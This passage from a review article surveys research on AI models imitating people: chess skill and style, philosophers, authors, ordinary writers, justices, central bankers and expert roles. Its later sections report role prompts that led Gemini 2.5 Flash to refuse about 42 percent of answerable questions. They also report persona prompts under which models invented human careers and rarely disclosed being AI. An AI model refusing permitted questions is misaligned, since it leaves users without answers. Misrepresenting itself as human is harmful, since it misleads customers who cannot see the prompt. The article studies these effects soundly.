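CHSM8 follows instructions about style well. When prompted to castle queenside and storm the enemy king with pawns, it castled queenside in 94 percent of its games, up from 13 percent. But when Badanin tried several requests for strong play and several for weak play, the model's rating stayed within the margin of error each time, even with "play like an 800 rated player" and "play badly on purpose".

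The training data explains this. Every game with a style description came from a player rated at least 2200, so the model never saw the words "play badly" paired with bad play. It did get worse when a prompt described specific bad habits, falling from a rating of 1794 to 1637 when told to bring its queen out early and push random pawns. A prompt to attack the king at all costs also lowered the final version's rating by about 150 points, although that prompt didn't ask for weak play. Sacrificing pieces for an attack is risky for a player that cannot calculate whether the attack will succeed.

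In CHSM8, different parts of a prompt control style and strength, and the model can only play at levels that its training connected with words. A user who types "play like a world champion" and sees the style change could easily conclude that the model is trying harder or playing better, even if its strength hasn't changed.

### Weak play with the knowledge intact

Maia-2, the successor to Maia, can play weakly on request because it learned from players of all levels. A setting selects which of 11 rating bands it imitates, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, while its weights stay the same. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model has less chess knowledge available at the low settings or uses the same knowledge differently. Its games can't show which is true, because both would produce the same blunders.

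They therefore used probes, as Sturgeon and colleagues did with models playing historical figures. As Maia-2 processes a position, it computes a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers recorded this list for thousands of positions and labeled each one by whether some fact was true of it, such as whether a knight attacked two more valuable pieces at once. They then fit a weighted sum of the numbers to predict the label and tested it on new positions. If the predictions are accurate, the network's activity contains that fact in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it to choose a move.

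Jiao and colleagues built probes for 172 such concepts, including threatened pieces, pins, forks and exposed kings. Each concept was present in half the positions, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The probes were right about 96 percent of the time at every skill setting, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only 0.57 percentage points between settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93 percent accurate at the lowest.

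This result is less surprising than it sounds, because another part of Maia-2 extracts board features before the skill setting has any influence, and a simple program can compute all 172 concepts from the current position. The probes don't test planning several moves ahead, which accounts for much of the difference between strong and weak players.

The second experiment is more informative because it tests whether the retained information is enough to choose a good move. Maia-2's output layer converts the 1,024 numbers into a score for each possible move. Jiao and colleagues retrained only this layer, so the information reaching it did not change. In the lowest band, with ratings below 1200, the retrained model chose the best move in 82.8 percent of positions, up from 14.4 percent.

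They also retrained the layer using only the network's activity at the highest skill setting, then tested it at the others. It still chose the best move 80.0 percent of the time in the lowest band. Maia-2 therefore still carries the information that supports strong moves when it imitates a beginner, and in nearly the same form. In another test, they left the weights unchanged and amplified the internal signals most closely associated with the relevant concept. This raised the rate of best moves to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent when they amplified random signals.

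The starting point of 14.4 percent is low partly because the experiment used only positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting and finds the best move at its highest. This selection also meant that the network could already solve every position. The experiment trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts. A layer trained on one concept usually did worse than the original layer on positions involving other concepts, so the experiment didn't turn a simulated beginner into a strong all-round player.

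Still, the results show that a convincing beginner's mistake is poor evidence about what a model knows. A real beginner who misses a fork may never have learned to notice one, while Maia-2 detects the fork and plays as if it weren't there. A teacher therefore could not use Maia-2 to find out whether explaining forks would help a real beginner. Its excess knowledge stays hidden because its moves look like a beginner's, whereas in hyper-accuracy the excess knowledge appears in the simulation's answers. The experiments cover skill levels in one chess network, not named people, and Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way.

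### Imitators that outplay their sources

A model that only imitates people can play chess better than any of them. Badanin cites *Transcendence* (2024), in which Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed this for models that nearly always choose their most likely move.

Suppose 40 percent of a group of amateurs find the best move in a position, and the rest split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that predicts the group perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40 percent and each mistake 10 percent. If it always plays its most likely move, it plays the best move every time, even though most of the amateurs miss it. The model has learned nothing beyond what the amateurs collectively knew. It does better because their mistakes are spread over six moves, so no single mistake is as likely as the best move. If the same 60 percent had all made one mistake, the model would make it too.

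*Transcendence* used networks trained only on games by players below a certain rating. In Badanin's tests, a network from that study with a limit of 1500 had a rating of 1733. This difference proves nothing by itself, because 1500 is an online rating and 1733 comes from games against a restricted engine.

A model that imitates one person can also play better than that person. If a club player finds the right defence six times out of ten and otherwise makes various mistakes, a model that predicts those probabilities exactly but always plays the most likely move will find the defence every time. A builder can avoid this by having the model choose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, so that it makes mistakes as often as the player does.

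Cancelling out occasional mistakes helps when the right move is already the most common one in the training games, but it can't supply a move that only Carlsen would find after long calculation in a new position.

### Whether move match measures style

Always playing the most likely move also raises move match, even when it makes the simulation less faithful. Suppose a player who often reaches a certain position attacks 60 percent of the time and defends the other 40 percent. A model that always attacks matches 60 percent of the player's moves. A model that attacks and defends as often as the player does, but not on the same occasions, matches

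0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

or 52 percent. The second model has captured the player's habits perfectly and gets the lower score.

In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette make a similar objection and propose a different measure. They describe each move by the board before and after it, use a neural network and a second compression method to reduce this to a point on a map, and divide the map into a 15-by-15 grid. They then compare how often the champion's moves and the model's moves fall in each cell. The score, called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

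The measure distinguishes between players. Among 16 champions, two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, while sets by different players differed by at least 0.101. The researchers then adapted Maia-2 to each champion and added a short search of possible continuations.

| Model | Move match | Divergence from the champion |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Adapted to the champion | 45.5% | 0.141 |
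| Adapted, with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

Search made the models much worse at predicting individual moves but brought their overall pattern of play closer to the champion's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues take this to mean that move match is a poor test of style, but they warn that search and compression may have blurred the differences between patterns. The models' average divergence from their subjects, 0.101, was also no smaller than the divergence between the two most similar champions. And because the measure combines all the moves before comparing them, a model could score well by making the right kinds of moves in the wrong positions.

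In Matilda, search raised move match instead of lowering it. Sogliuzzo and colleagues let the search choose the move, while Matilda uses an engine's analysis as evidence of what a strong human would play. The fall from 45.5 to 26.3 percent therefore came from one way of using search and does not show that search in general makes a model play less like a champion.

Frisoni and colleagues also consider move match too weak a test by itself, so they check whether each grandmaster model gives higher probability to its own grandmaster's moves than to those of the other nine. Sogliuzzo and colleagues compare each adapted model only with its own champion, so the improvement they report could mean that search makes every model play more like grandmasters in general. Badanin avoids this problem by comparing right and wrong names. The faults of move match affect both names in much the same way, so they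 are unlikely to explain why the right name did better for 88 of 99 players.

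## Imitating writers, philosophers and professional judgement

No tool can grade philosophy or fiction the way a chess engine can grade a simulated champion's moves, so researchers usually ask readers to compare the imitation with a text written by a person, without telling them which is which. The results depend heavily on who the readers are and what they compare. Simulated court votes and interest-rate decisions are easier to score because the real decisions eventually become public, but few tests isolate what one named person would decide.

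### The Dennett experiment

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes an early test with Daniel Dennett, who supplied his own texts. In March 2022 the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Dennett then answered ten questions on subjects such as free will, God and whether a robot could have beliefs, in 40 to 122 words each. The model answered each question four times. The researchers discarded answers that were too short, and two for other reasons, but did not select answers for quality.

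The 425 participants saw all five answers to a question in random order and tried to pick the human one. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled what Dennett might say. The online participants, who mostly hadn't heard of Dennett, instead rated how much each answer resembled what a real philosopher might say.

| Participants | Number | Picked Dennett's answer | Average rating, Dennett | Average rating, model |
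|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Online participants with degrees | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Random guessing would score 20 percent, and the researchers had predicted that experts would score at least 80. Experts would score 51 percent if they recognised Dennett's answer on about 39 percent of the questions and guessed at random on the rest. Some of that recognition probably came from a superficial clue. Experts did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model used surnames or pronouns.

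The score measures only whether people can tell the answers apart. The design also helped the model, because people chose among four machine answers and one real one, so a single convincing machine answer could mislead them. Someone who asks the model a question once gets a typical answer, which experts rated between "a little" and "somewhat" like Dennett. Experts never picked 9 of the 40 machine answers as Dennett's. One of these described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Experts rated its resemblance to Dennett at 1.20, while the online participants rated its resemblance to a philosopher at 3.59.

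Picking out Dennett's real answer is also different from judging whether an answer is sound or expresses his view. On the robot question, only 5 of 25 experts chose the real answer, in which Dennett denied that today's smart machines have beliefs. Eleven chose a machine answer saying that some existing robots do. Dennett's early work can be read as supporting that answer, and he later told the researchers he wished he had added that chess computers are very limited agents with beliefs of a kind. A single short answer, like a single survey response, is an imperfect record of what someone thinks.

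The model was not simply copying, since its answers shared only 21 strings of six or more words with the training texts, mostly stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of". But Schwitzgebel and colleagues caution that it "did not reliably produce outputs representing Dennett's views", and that students might consult such a model instead of reading the author. They also expect that experts would have told the model from Dennett in a real conversation with follow-up questions. GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the 51 percent is now mainly of historical interest. Even if experts picked out Dennett's answers only 20 percent of the time against a newer model, that would not show that the model's answers were his views.

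### Imitating acclaimed authors

A newer study of prose, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), tested AI models against 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Writers and models got the same instructions: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed outline of the content of another passage.

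GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from these instructions alone. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passage it had to imitate. Readers then compared an AI excerpt with a human one without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they picked the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the excerpt that better captured its voice. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people.

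| Share of comparisons in which readers picked the AI excerpt | Style, prompted | Quality, prompted | Style, fine-tuned | Quality, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The paper mostly reports odds ratios, which sound more dramatic. For trained writers judging style after fine-tuning, the odds ratio is 8.16. This divides the odds of picking the AI excerpt by the odds of picking the human one, which squares the ordinary odds: 74 ÷ 26 is about 2.85, and 2.85² is about 8.1. The writers therefore picked the AI excerpt nearly three times as often as the human one, not eight times. (The table's percentages for prompted models are conversions of the published odds ratios by the same rule.)

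Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions. Readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's style for 29 of the 30 authors, and how much an author had written made no clear difference. The prompted models are now old, so newer ones may do better without fine-tuning.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from resembling the particular author. A detector of AI-written text flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. When the models had only been prompted, the trained writers tended to reject excerpts that the detector rated as more AI-like, partly because these contained more clichés. Fine-tuned excerpts may therefore have seemed closer to Atwood partly because they sounded less like a chatbot. The experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned on a different good author, which would have helped to separate the two effects. In chess,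 extra training on strong players in general improved the match with a player's moves almost as much as giving the model the right name, and training on good fiction in general could have a similar effect.

The AI also competed only with other imitators. Its 74 percent success rate shows that it often imitates an author better than a talented young writer does, but not that readers would mistake the result for the author's work. The outline supplied the content, so neither the writers nor the AI had to decide what Atwood would write about.

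### What blind readers can judge

Hiding the source prevents readers from favoring a famous author or marking down a machine, but it doesn't make them good judges of resemblance. In the comparisons with prompted models, the trained writers agreed moderately well about style, with a kappa of 0.58. General readers agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.10. General readers' combined preferences are useful evidence of what the public likes, but one general reader's opinion is almost no evidence of whether an excerpt sounds like its supposed author.

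The reasons readers gave help explain this. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports on the same writing experiment with 131 general readers. They mostly cited flow, clarity and emotional impact, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, which are much closer to what distinguishes one author from another.

The researchers later told writers that they had preferred AI excerpts, and interviewed 21 of them. Many no longer trusted their own ability to recognise good writing. Some began to define good writing less by the text and more by the process and intention behind it. Those are reasonable things to value, but a blind comparison can't measure them. The experiment also doesn't show whether readers would still prefer the AI text if they knew its source.

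### Imitating ordinary people

Most people haven't published enough to train a model on, so an imitator has to work from a few samples. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of imitation on 400 ordinary writers in *Catch Me If You Can?*. They gave models five texts by one writer and a summary of another, and asked the models to write the summarised text in that writer's style. Software trained to recognise whether two texts have the same author then compared the imitation with the original. The researchers also ran the test without samples. The table shows how often the software classified Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitations as the writer's own.

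| Type of text | Five samples | No samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| Emails | 96.4% | 86.0% |
| Online forum posts | 65.9% | 53.3% |
| Blogs | 21.3% | 10.4% |

The high news score is weak evidence that the model imitated each journalist's style, because giving it samples of their writing added only 3.5 points. Journalists tend to cover their own topics, and the summary gave away the topic, so the software accepted articles even when the model had no samples. On blogs, samples doubled the acceptance rate, but the software still rejected almost four fifths of the imitations. Going from two samples to ten made little difference.

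*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models and better control for topic. Each model read three product reviews by an Amazon customer and wrote a review of something in a different category. The researchers chose 100 customers whose style was so consistent that the software accepted all of their own reviews as matching. It accepted 32.5 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations, 2.5 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's and 1.5 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's. It accepted none by GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro or DeepSeek 3.2.

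Gemini's lead came with extensive copying. Its reviews repeated 743 sentences exactly under a simple prompt, and 690 under a longer prompt that told it not to copy. The researchers found only 58 exact repeats in total when they compared each customer's own reviews with one another. One imitation kept a customer's lament that began "WHY hadn't I thought of that brand before" and changed little except the product. Sentences like this raise the software's measure of similarity to the customer's style, but they don't show that the model could write a new sentence as the customer would.

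These poor results don't contradict the success with famous authors, because the studies set different tasks. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the model entire books and tested whether it could beat another imitator, while Gupta and Ishihara gave it three of a customer's reviews and tested whether the result was as close to the customer's writing as the customer's other reviews were. Gupta and Ishihara also cite a study in which attacks designed to fool authorship software did better, succeeding up to 78 percent of the time.

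### Predicting Supreme Court votes

Professional decisions allow a stricter test because the person being simulated later gives a public answer. The decision must come after the model's training data ends, since otherwise the model may have memorized it. The model must also predict decisions better than a simple rule that ignores the details of the case.

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 on 14 terms of US Supreme Court cases. The fine-tuned model then predicted whether each justice would vote to affirm or reverse the lower court in the term that began in October 2024.

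| Forecast | Votes predicted correctly | Cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 74% | 82% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Crowd of human forecasters | 81% | 76% |

Always predicting "reverse" works well because the Court chooses its own cases and tends to take those it thinks the lower court got wrong. The model beat this rule by nine points on both measures. It also predicted more case outcomes correctly than the human crowd, but the difference was three or four cases in a term of about 56. Feldman, who writes the newsletter *Legalytics*, points out that a forecaster can get most votes right and still miss the outcome by misjudging the pivotal justices. Votes matter more for simulating an individual justice, and the crowd was clearly better at predicting them. However, the crowd had an advantage because people could read commentary and revise their forecasts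 until just before the ruling.

Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the term opened, so its training data could not have included the decisions. A smaller risk remains because Stiglitz used other advanced language models to extract information from the briefs and lower-court rulings. If any of those models had been trained on text about the outcomes, the extracted information could have contained hints of them.

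The model's input also included each justice's questions at oral argument. These helped a great deal with Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but hardly at all with Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. Part of the model's success therefore came from the justices' own reactions to the case. A simulated adviser responding to a new problem has no such clues from the real adviser.

*Predicting the Court* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case from the term that opened in October 2025, after all four models had been released. Much of their accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment, so a fair baseline would be to assume that each justice votes with their usual allies. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Simulated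 survey participants similarly follow their party's line too closely.

The closest attempt to simulate the justices separately is *Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023), which trained nine models, each on one justice's written opinions. Together, the models predicted the outcomes of 96 cases with better-than-chance accuracy. Chance is a weak standard because, by Feldman's figures, the side that brings the appeal has historically won at least 66 percent of the time. The decisions also date from 2010 to 2016, so they could have been in the base model's training data.

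If a forecast is published before the ruling, the AI can't have remembered the outcome. The National Law Review published three AI platforms' predictions for *Chatrie* while the case was pending before the Court. Two predicted a 5–4 reversal, and the third predicted a 7–2 reversal. It would take many such forecasts to establish accuracy.

### Predicting central bankers

There is even less evidence about individual central bankers. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated the committee that sets US interest rates, with GPT-4o playing each voting member. Each prompt contained the member's biography, policy leanings and public statements, along with the economic data available at the time. Over 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulation correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, cut or hold rates 90.8 percent of the time. Always predicting no change would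 have been right 66.1 percent of the time.

Only 22 of these meetings took place after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. When the researchers asked the model directly, it could state the decision for 97.2 percent of meetings. They argue that the simulation wasn't relying on memory, because nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings the model remembered correctly, and because its average error hardly rose after October 2023. But the later meetings were much easier to predict, which the second argument doesn't take into account. The Federal Reserve cut rates at six of them, by 1.75 percentage points in total, and left rates alone at the other 16. The table compares average errors in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and its "no change" column was calculated from the actual rate changes.

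| Meetings | Number | Simulation's error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training data ended | 196 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| After training data ended | 22 | 9.1 | 8.0 |

The simulation had a lower average error than the simple rule of predicting "no change" only at meetings that GPT-4o's training data could have covered. It got the direction right at 18 of the 23 meetings from September 2023 onward, compared with 17 for the rule. This doesn't prove that the earlier success came from memory, since 22 meetings is a small sample and "no change" misses every turning point by definition. But the simulation also missed the turning point in September 2024, when it predicted a rate of 5.33 percent and the Federal Reserve cut its rate from 5.375 to 4.875 percent.

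These scores also measure the committee's decision, so errors about individual members can cancel out. In an invented scenario of high inflation and rising unemployment, a committee with four added "hawks", who favour higher rates, ended with a rate 1.68 percentage points above that of a committee with four added "doves". The personas clearly affect the simulated decision, but there is no real meeting to show whether those people would have voted that way.

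*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75 percent accuracy for another simulated committee on meetings in 2023 and 2024, which corresponds to 15 of 16. Always predicting "no change" would have been right at nine of them. The difference is large, but a language model in use by late 2025 could well have read about those meetings in training, and this score is also for the committee as a whole.

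### From a known position to a new one

An imitation can reproduce someone's style, a position the person already holds, or the reasoning that would lead the person to a position on something new. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how the lawyer Adam Unikowsky simulated himself by giving Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued and having it answer the justices' actual questions. Separate software imitated his voice, and the likeness was "eerily on point", but it would have been just as convincing with worse answers. Many of the answers were plausible too, though Claude sometimes missed the point of a question.

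A position can be even easier to reproduce than a style, because the builder may have written it into the prompt. Kazinnik and Sinclair describe Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve chair in their 2026 simulations, as an inflation hawk who thinks current conditions warrant rate cuts. If the simulated Warsh then recommends a cut, it may only be repeating its instructions. A better test would use a situation the description doesn't cover, such as a series of bank failures, and compare the recommendation with what the real Warsh later said.

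The free will question in the Dennett experiment shows that a machine answer can convince experts by stating a philosopher's familiar position without his argument. Eleven experts chose a machine answer that distinguished different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. This is a standard point among compatibilists like Dennett, who hold that free will can exist even if physical forces determine everything we do. Eight experts chose Dennett's real answer, which argued that people who can ask for reasons and consider whether they are persuasive already have a kind of freedom worth keeping. The machine answer fits his position but does not make that argument.

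Some newer tests come closer to measuring reasoning. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) builds a profile of a justice's legal philosophy from opinions written before the case in question, then compares predictions made with and without it. This can show whether knowing how a justice reasons helps to predict a new answer. But the model may have learned the real outcome in training, and the prompt only tells it not to use that information. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) simulates the questions a particular justice would ask at oral argument. Questions can reveal what a justice finds difficult about a case, which a vote to affirm or reverse doesn't show.

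Good legal reasoning may also differ from a real judge's reasoning. *Judge AI* (2026) compares how GPT, law students and human judges decided an appeal against a conviction. The experiment varied what precedent required and how sympathetic the defendant was. GPT followed precedent, and sympathy had no significant effect on its decisions. The judges were more likely than GPT to reverse a sympathetic defendant's conviction when precedent required upholding it. The experiment didn't simulate named judges, but it suggests that a simulation of one might apply precedent more consistently than the real judge does, and so give a lawyer the wrong forecast when the client is sympathetic.

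## Does an expert's name or role make the answers better?

People also give models expert roles without wanting to simulate anybody. They type "You are a world-class physicist" in the hope of a better answer to a physics question, and AI companies have encouraged this. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Google guide that tells users to "assign a role", Anthropic documentation that offers "You are an expert AI tax analyst" as a template, and OpenAI materials that suggest "You are a world-class Python developer".

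An expert role might steer a language model toward the best of what it has learned, because the model continues text in a plausible way and text by physicists contains more correct physics than text by everyone else. Similarly, the chess network Maia-2 plays well or badly with the same weights, depending on its skill setting. But a role can only help if the model would otherwise give less than its best answer, and companies already train chat assistants to answer correctly without one.

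A role can't add to a model's knowledge, because a prompt such as "You are a neurosurgeon" contains no information about how to do neurosurgery. It can change the tone and emphasis of the answer, and whether the model answers at all.

A person's name gives a model more information than a job title, because it can point to particular writings in the training data. Using the name may bring the answers closer to the person's known views, just as the right name brought a chess model's moves slightly closer to the player's, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. The two main experiments on accuracy used roles instead of the names of particular experts, so they are only indirect evidence about a simulated Stephen King.

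### Experts and toddlers on graduate-level questions

Basil and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from two hard multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field get about 65 percent right, and skilled outsiders with unrestricted web access get 34 percent. MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question, supplied the other 300 questions, on engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt because answers can vary between runs.

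The prompts cast the model as a world-class expert in one of eight subjects, as a layperson, as a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", or as a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The baseline had no such role, but it wasn't quite neutral because a standard instruction told the model that it was "a very intelligent assistant".

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably beat the baseline for any model, whether the expertise matched the question, came from a neighbouring field (a mathematician answering physics questions) or was unrelated (an economist answering them). The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 16.4). Basil and colleagues consider this a quirk of that model, but with so many combinations of prompt and model, it could also be luck.

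On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert role, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with all five expert roles in that comparison. The engineering expert role added 8.9 points, with a range of 3.3 to 14.8. Someone who used only this model would have had good reason to keep the prompt, but its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not show the same gain. Users would therefore have to repeat the test with every new model.

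Roles that imply ignorance had a more consistent effect. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the toddler role lowered GPT-4o's, and both the toddler and layperson roles lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Roles that implied more ignorance tended to lower accuracy more. The effect still depends on the model and the wording, since the "weak student" label that Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 hardly changed its score.

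A role can also make a model less likely to answer. When the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert in an unrelated field, it refused in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, or about 42 percent, usually on the ground that it lacked the relevant expertise. If a model would otherwise get 60 percent of the questions right and the grader counts refusals as wrong, refusing 42 percent of them at random would lower its score to about 35 percent without any loss of knowledge. The refusals are a fairly realistic portrayal of an economist facing a question about organic chemistry, but the role only hinders someone who wants the answer.

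Adding a role can greatly change the results on individual questions, for better or worse, in ways the averages don't show. A user who sees a role turn one wrong answer into a right one has therefore learned very little about whether the role helps in general.

### Better manners, worse recall

Factual tests don't measure everything people use roles to improve. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) also examined tone, format and refusals in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They used three kinds of test. The first, MMLU, is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge that is easier than MMLU-Pro. The second, MT-Bench, has open-ended tasks in eight categories, from writing to coding, and another language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. The third measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. They tested short and long versions of 12 roles, including an expert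 for each MT-Bench category.

In the main comparison, accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6 percent without a role to 68.0 percent with a short one and 66.3 percent with a long one. On the open-ended tasks, long expert roles raised the grade in five categories, including extracting information from a text (by 0.65) and science (by 0.60), but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. In one example, a model without a role correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35 in 36, but when given the role of a mathematics expert, it started by adding 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes.

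The gains came from presentation. When asked to draft an email requesting feedback on a financial report, a model in the role of a writing expert added a subject line, a courteous opening and a list of points to comment on, and its grade rose from 7 to 9. Hu and colleagues say that the science role added no facts but moved answers toward a structured format that the grading model scored higher. Better formatting helps a user who wants a tidy email, but someone reading the scores could easily mistake it for an improvement in the science.

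Hu and colleagues then compared how five models performed with no role, with the expert role that matched each task, and on average across all 12 roles. That average works like a wrong-name control, because most of the roles have nothing to do with the question.

| Model | MMLU, no role | MMLU, matching expert | MMLU, average of 12 roles | Open-ended tasks, no role | Open-ended tasks, matching expert |
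|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

All five models did worse on MMLU when given a matching expert role, which was hardly better than an arbitrary one. The evidence for gains elsewhere is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On the open-ended tasks, the average grade rose for two models and fell for three. Mistral's grade fell in all eight categories, including writing. The margin of error for a single category is often around half a point, so some of the gains in individual categories could be due to chance.

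Llama's loss is too large to be a simple failure of recall. Its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3 to 21.8 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, though its weights still held whatever had produced the higher score. The model may have picked the same letter over and over, or answered in a form that the scoring software missed. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role pushes a model into following instructions at the expense of recall. That may explain the smaller losses, but explaining a score this low requires checking the answers themselves.

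The two R1 models, which had extra training on long chains of reasoning, did better on reasoning, coding and science tasks when given almost any role. R1-Llama's coding grade rose from 5.70 to 6.30 with the matching expert and to 6.13 with the average role. In mathematics, the average role scored 7.15 and the matching expert 6.55. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra text in the prompt triggers more reasoning, and that the expertise it names is largely irrelevant.

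A role can also change how often a model refuses. A "Safety Monitor" role raised a model's refusal rate from 53.2 to 70.9 percent on JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to get around safety training. Kassis's one-line personas, however, seemed to make the model less likely to decline questions about experts' views. Whether a role increases or reduces refusals depends on the kind of person it describes, so a builder should look at refusals separately instead of counting them all as errors or all as good judgement.

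Hu and colleagues also built a system that uses these effects selectively. The model writes practice questions and answers each with and without an expert role. It then compares the two answers in both orders and keeps the expert's version only if it wins both times. Further training stores the behavior shown in the winning answers in a small add-on to the model, and a switch learns to predict from the question whether the add-on will help. In Qwen 2.5, the switch used the add-on for about 6 percent of MMLU questions and for 73 to 78 percent of harmful requests. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at 71.7 percent, while the average grade on open-ended tasks rose from 7.56 to 7.76. The improvement is modest, but it shows that a builder can keep some of a role's benefits without losing accuracy.

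Neither study includes a model released in 2026. The newest models Basil and colleagues tested were o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the five in the table are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Newer models may lose less accuracy when they play a role, or gain less polish because their default answers are already well organised. But the reason for doubting that a role adds knowledge applies to models of any age or size.

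### Invented careers

A role also affects how a model explains its expertise. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, one of four human careers. The neurosurgeon's prompt, for instance, mentioned renown, 25 years of experience and top medical centres. In each conversation, the model answered four questions in turn about how it had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were and how it could justify its methods. Another model checked whether each answer acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that it came from an AI. An acknowledgment counted even if the rest of the answer stayed in character.

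| Role in the prompt | Answers acknowledging an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| No role | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

These figures average all four questions. When first asked about the source of its knowledge, the simulated neurosurgeon acknowledged being an AI in only 3.8 percent of answers, and the financial adviser did so in 35.4 percent. These first answers are probably more relevant to ordinary use, since few people would ask an adviser four questions in a row about the basis of its expertise.

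In one conversation, the model described attending medical school, completing a six-year residency and performing thousands of operations. Its answers also included warnings about uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge. Coming from someone with 25 years of practice, such warnings sound like professional modesty rather than a reason to be on guard. The user would have to separate a sensible warning about the answer from the fictional biography.

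The prompt told the model that it was a neurosurgeon, so the prompt's author had asked for an invented career, much as a novelist invents one for a character. There was also nobody to mislead in Diep's experiment. An invented residency becomes a problem when a company writes the prompt and a customer reads the answer, because the customer usually doesn't see the prompt and may believe the career is real.

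None of the four questions directly asked whether the speaker was an AI. Failing to mention it is less serious than denying it, and Diep's two categories don't separate an outright false claim from a vague answer. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) labels explicit claims to be human separately from ambiguous replies. It also includes a harder condition in which the prompt tells the model to be a 20-year-old woman called Jane and never to say that it is an AI.

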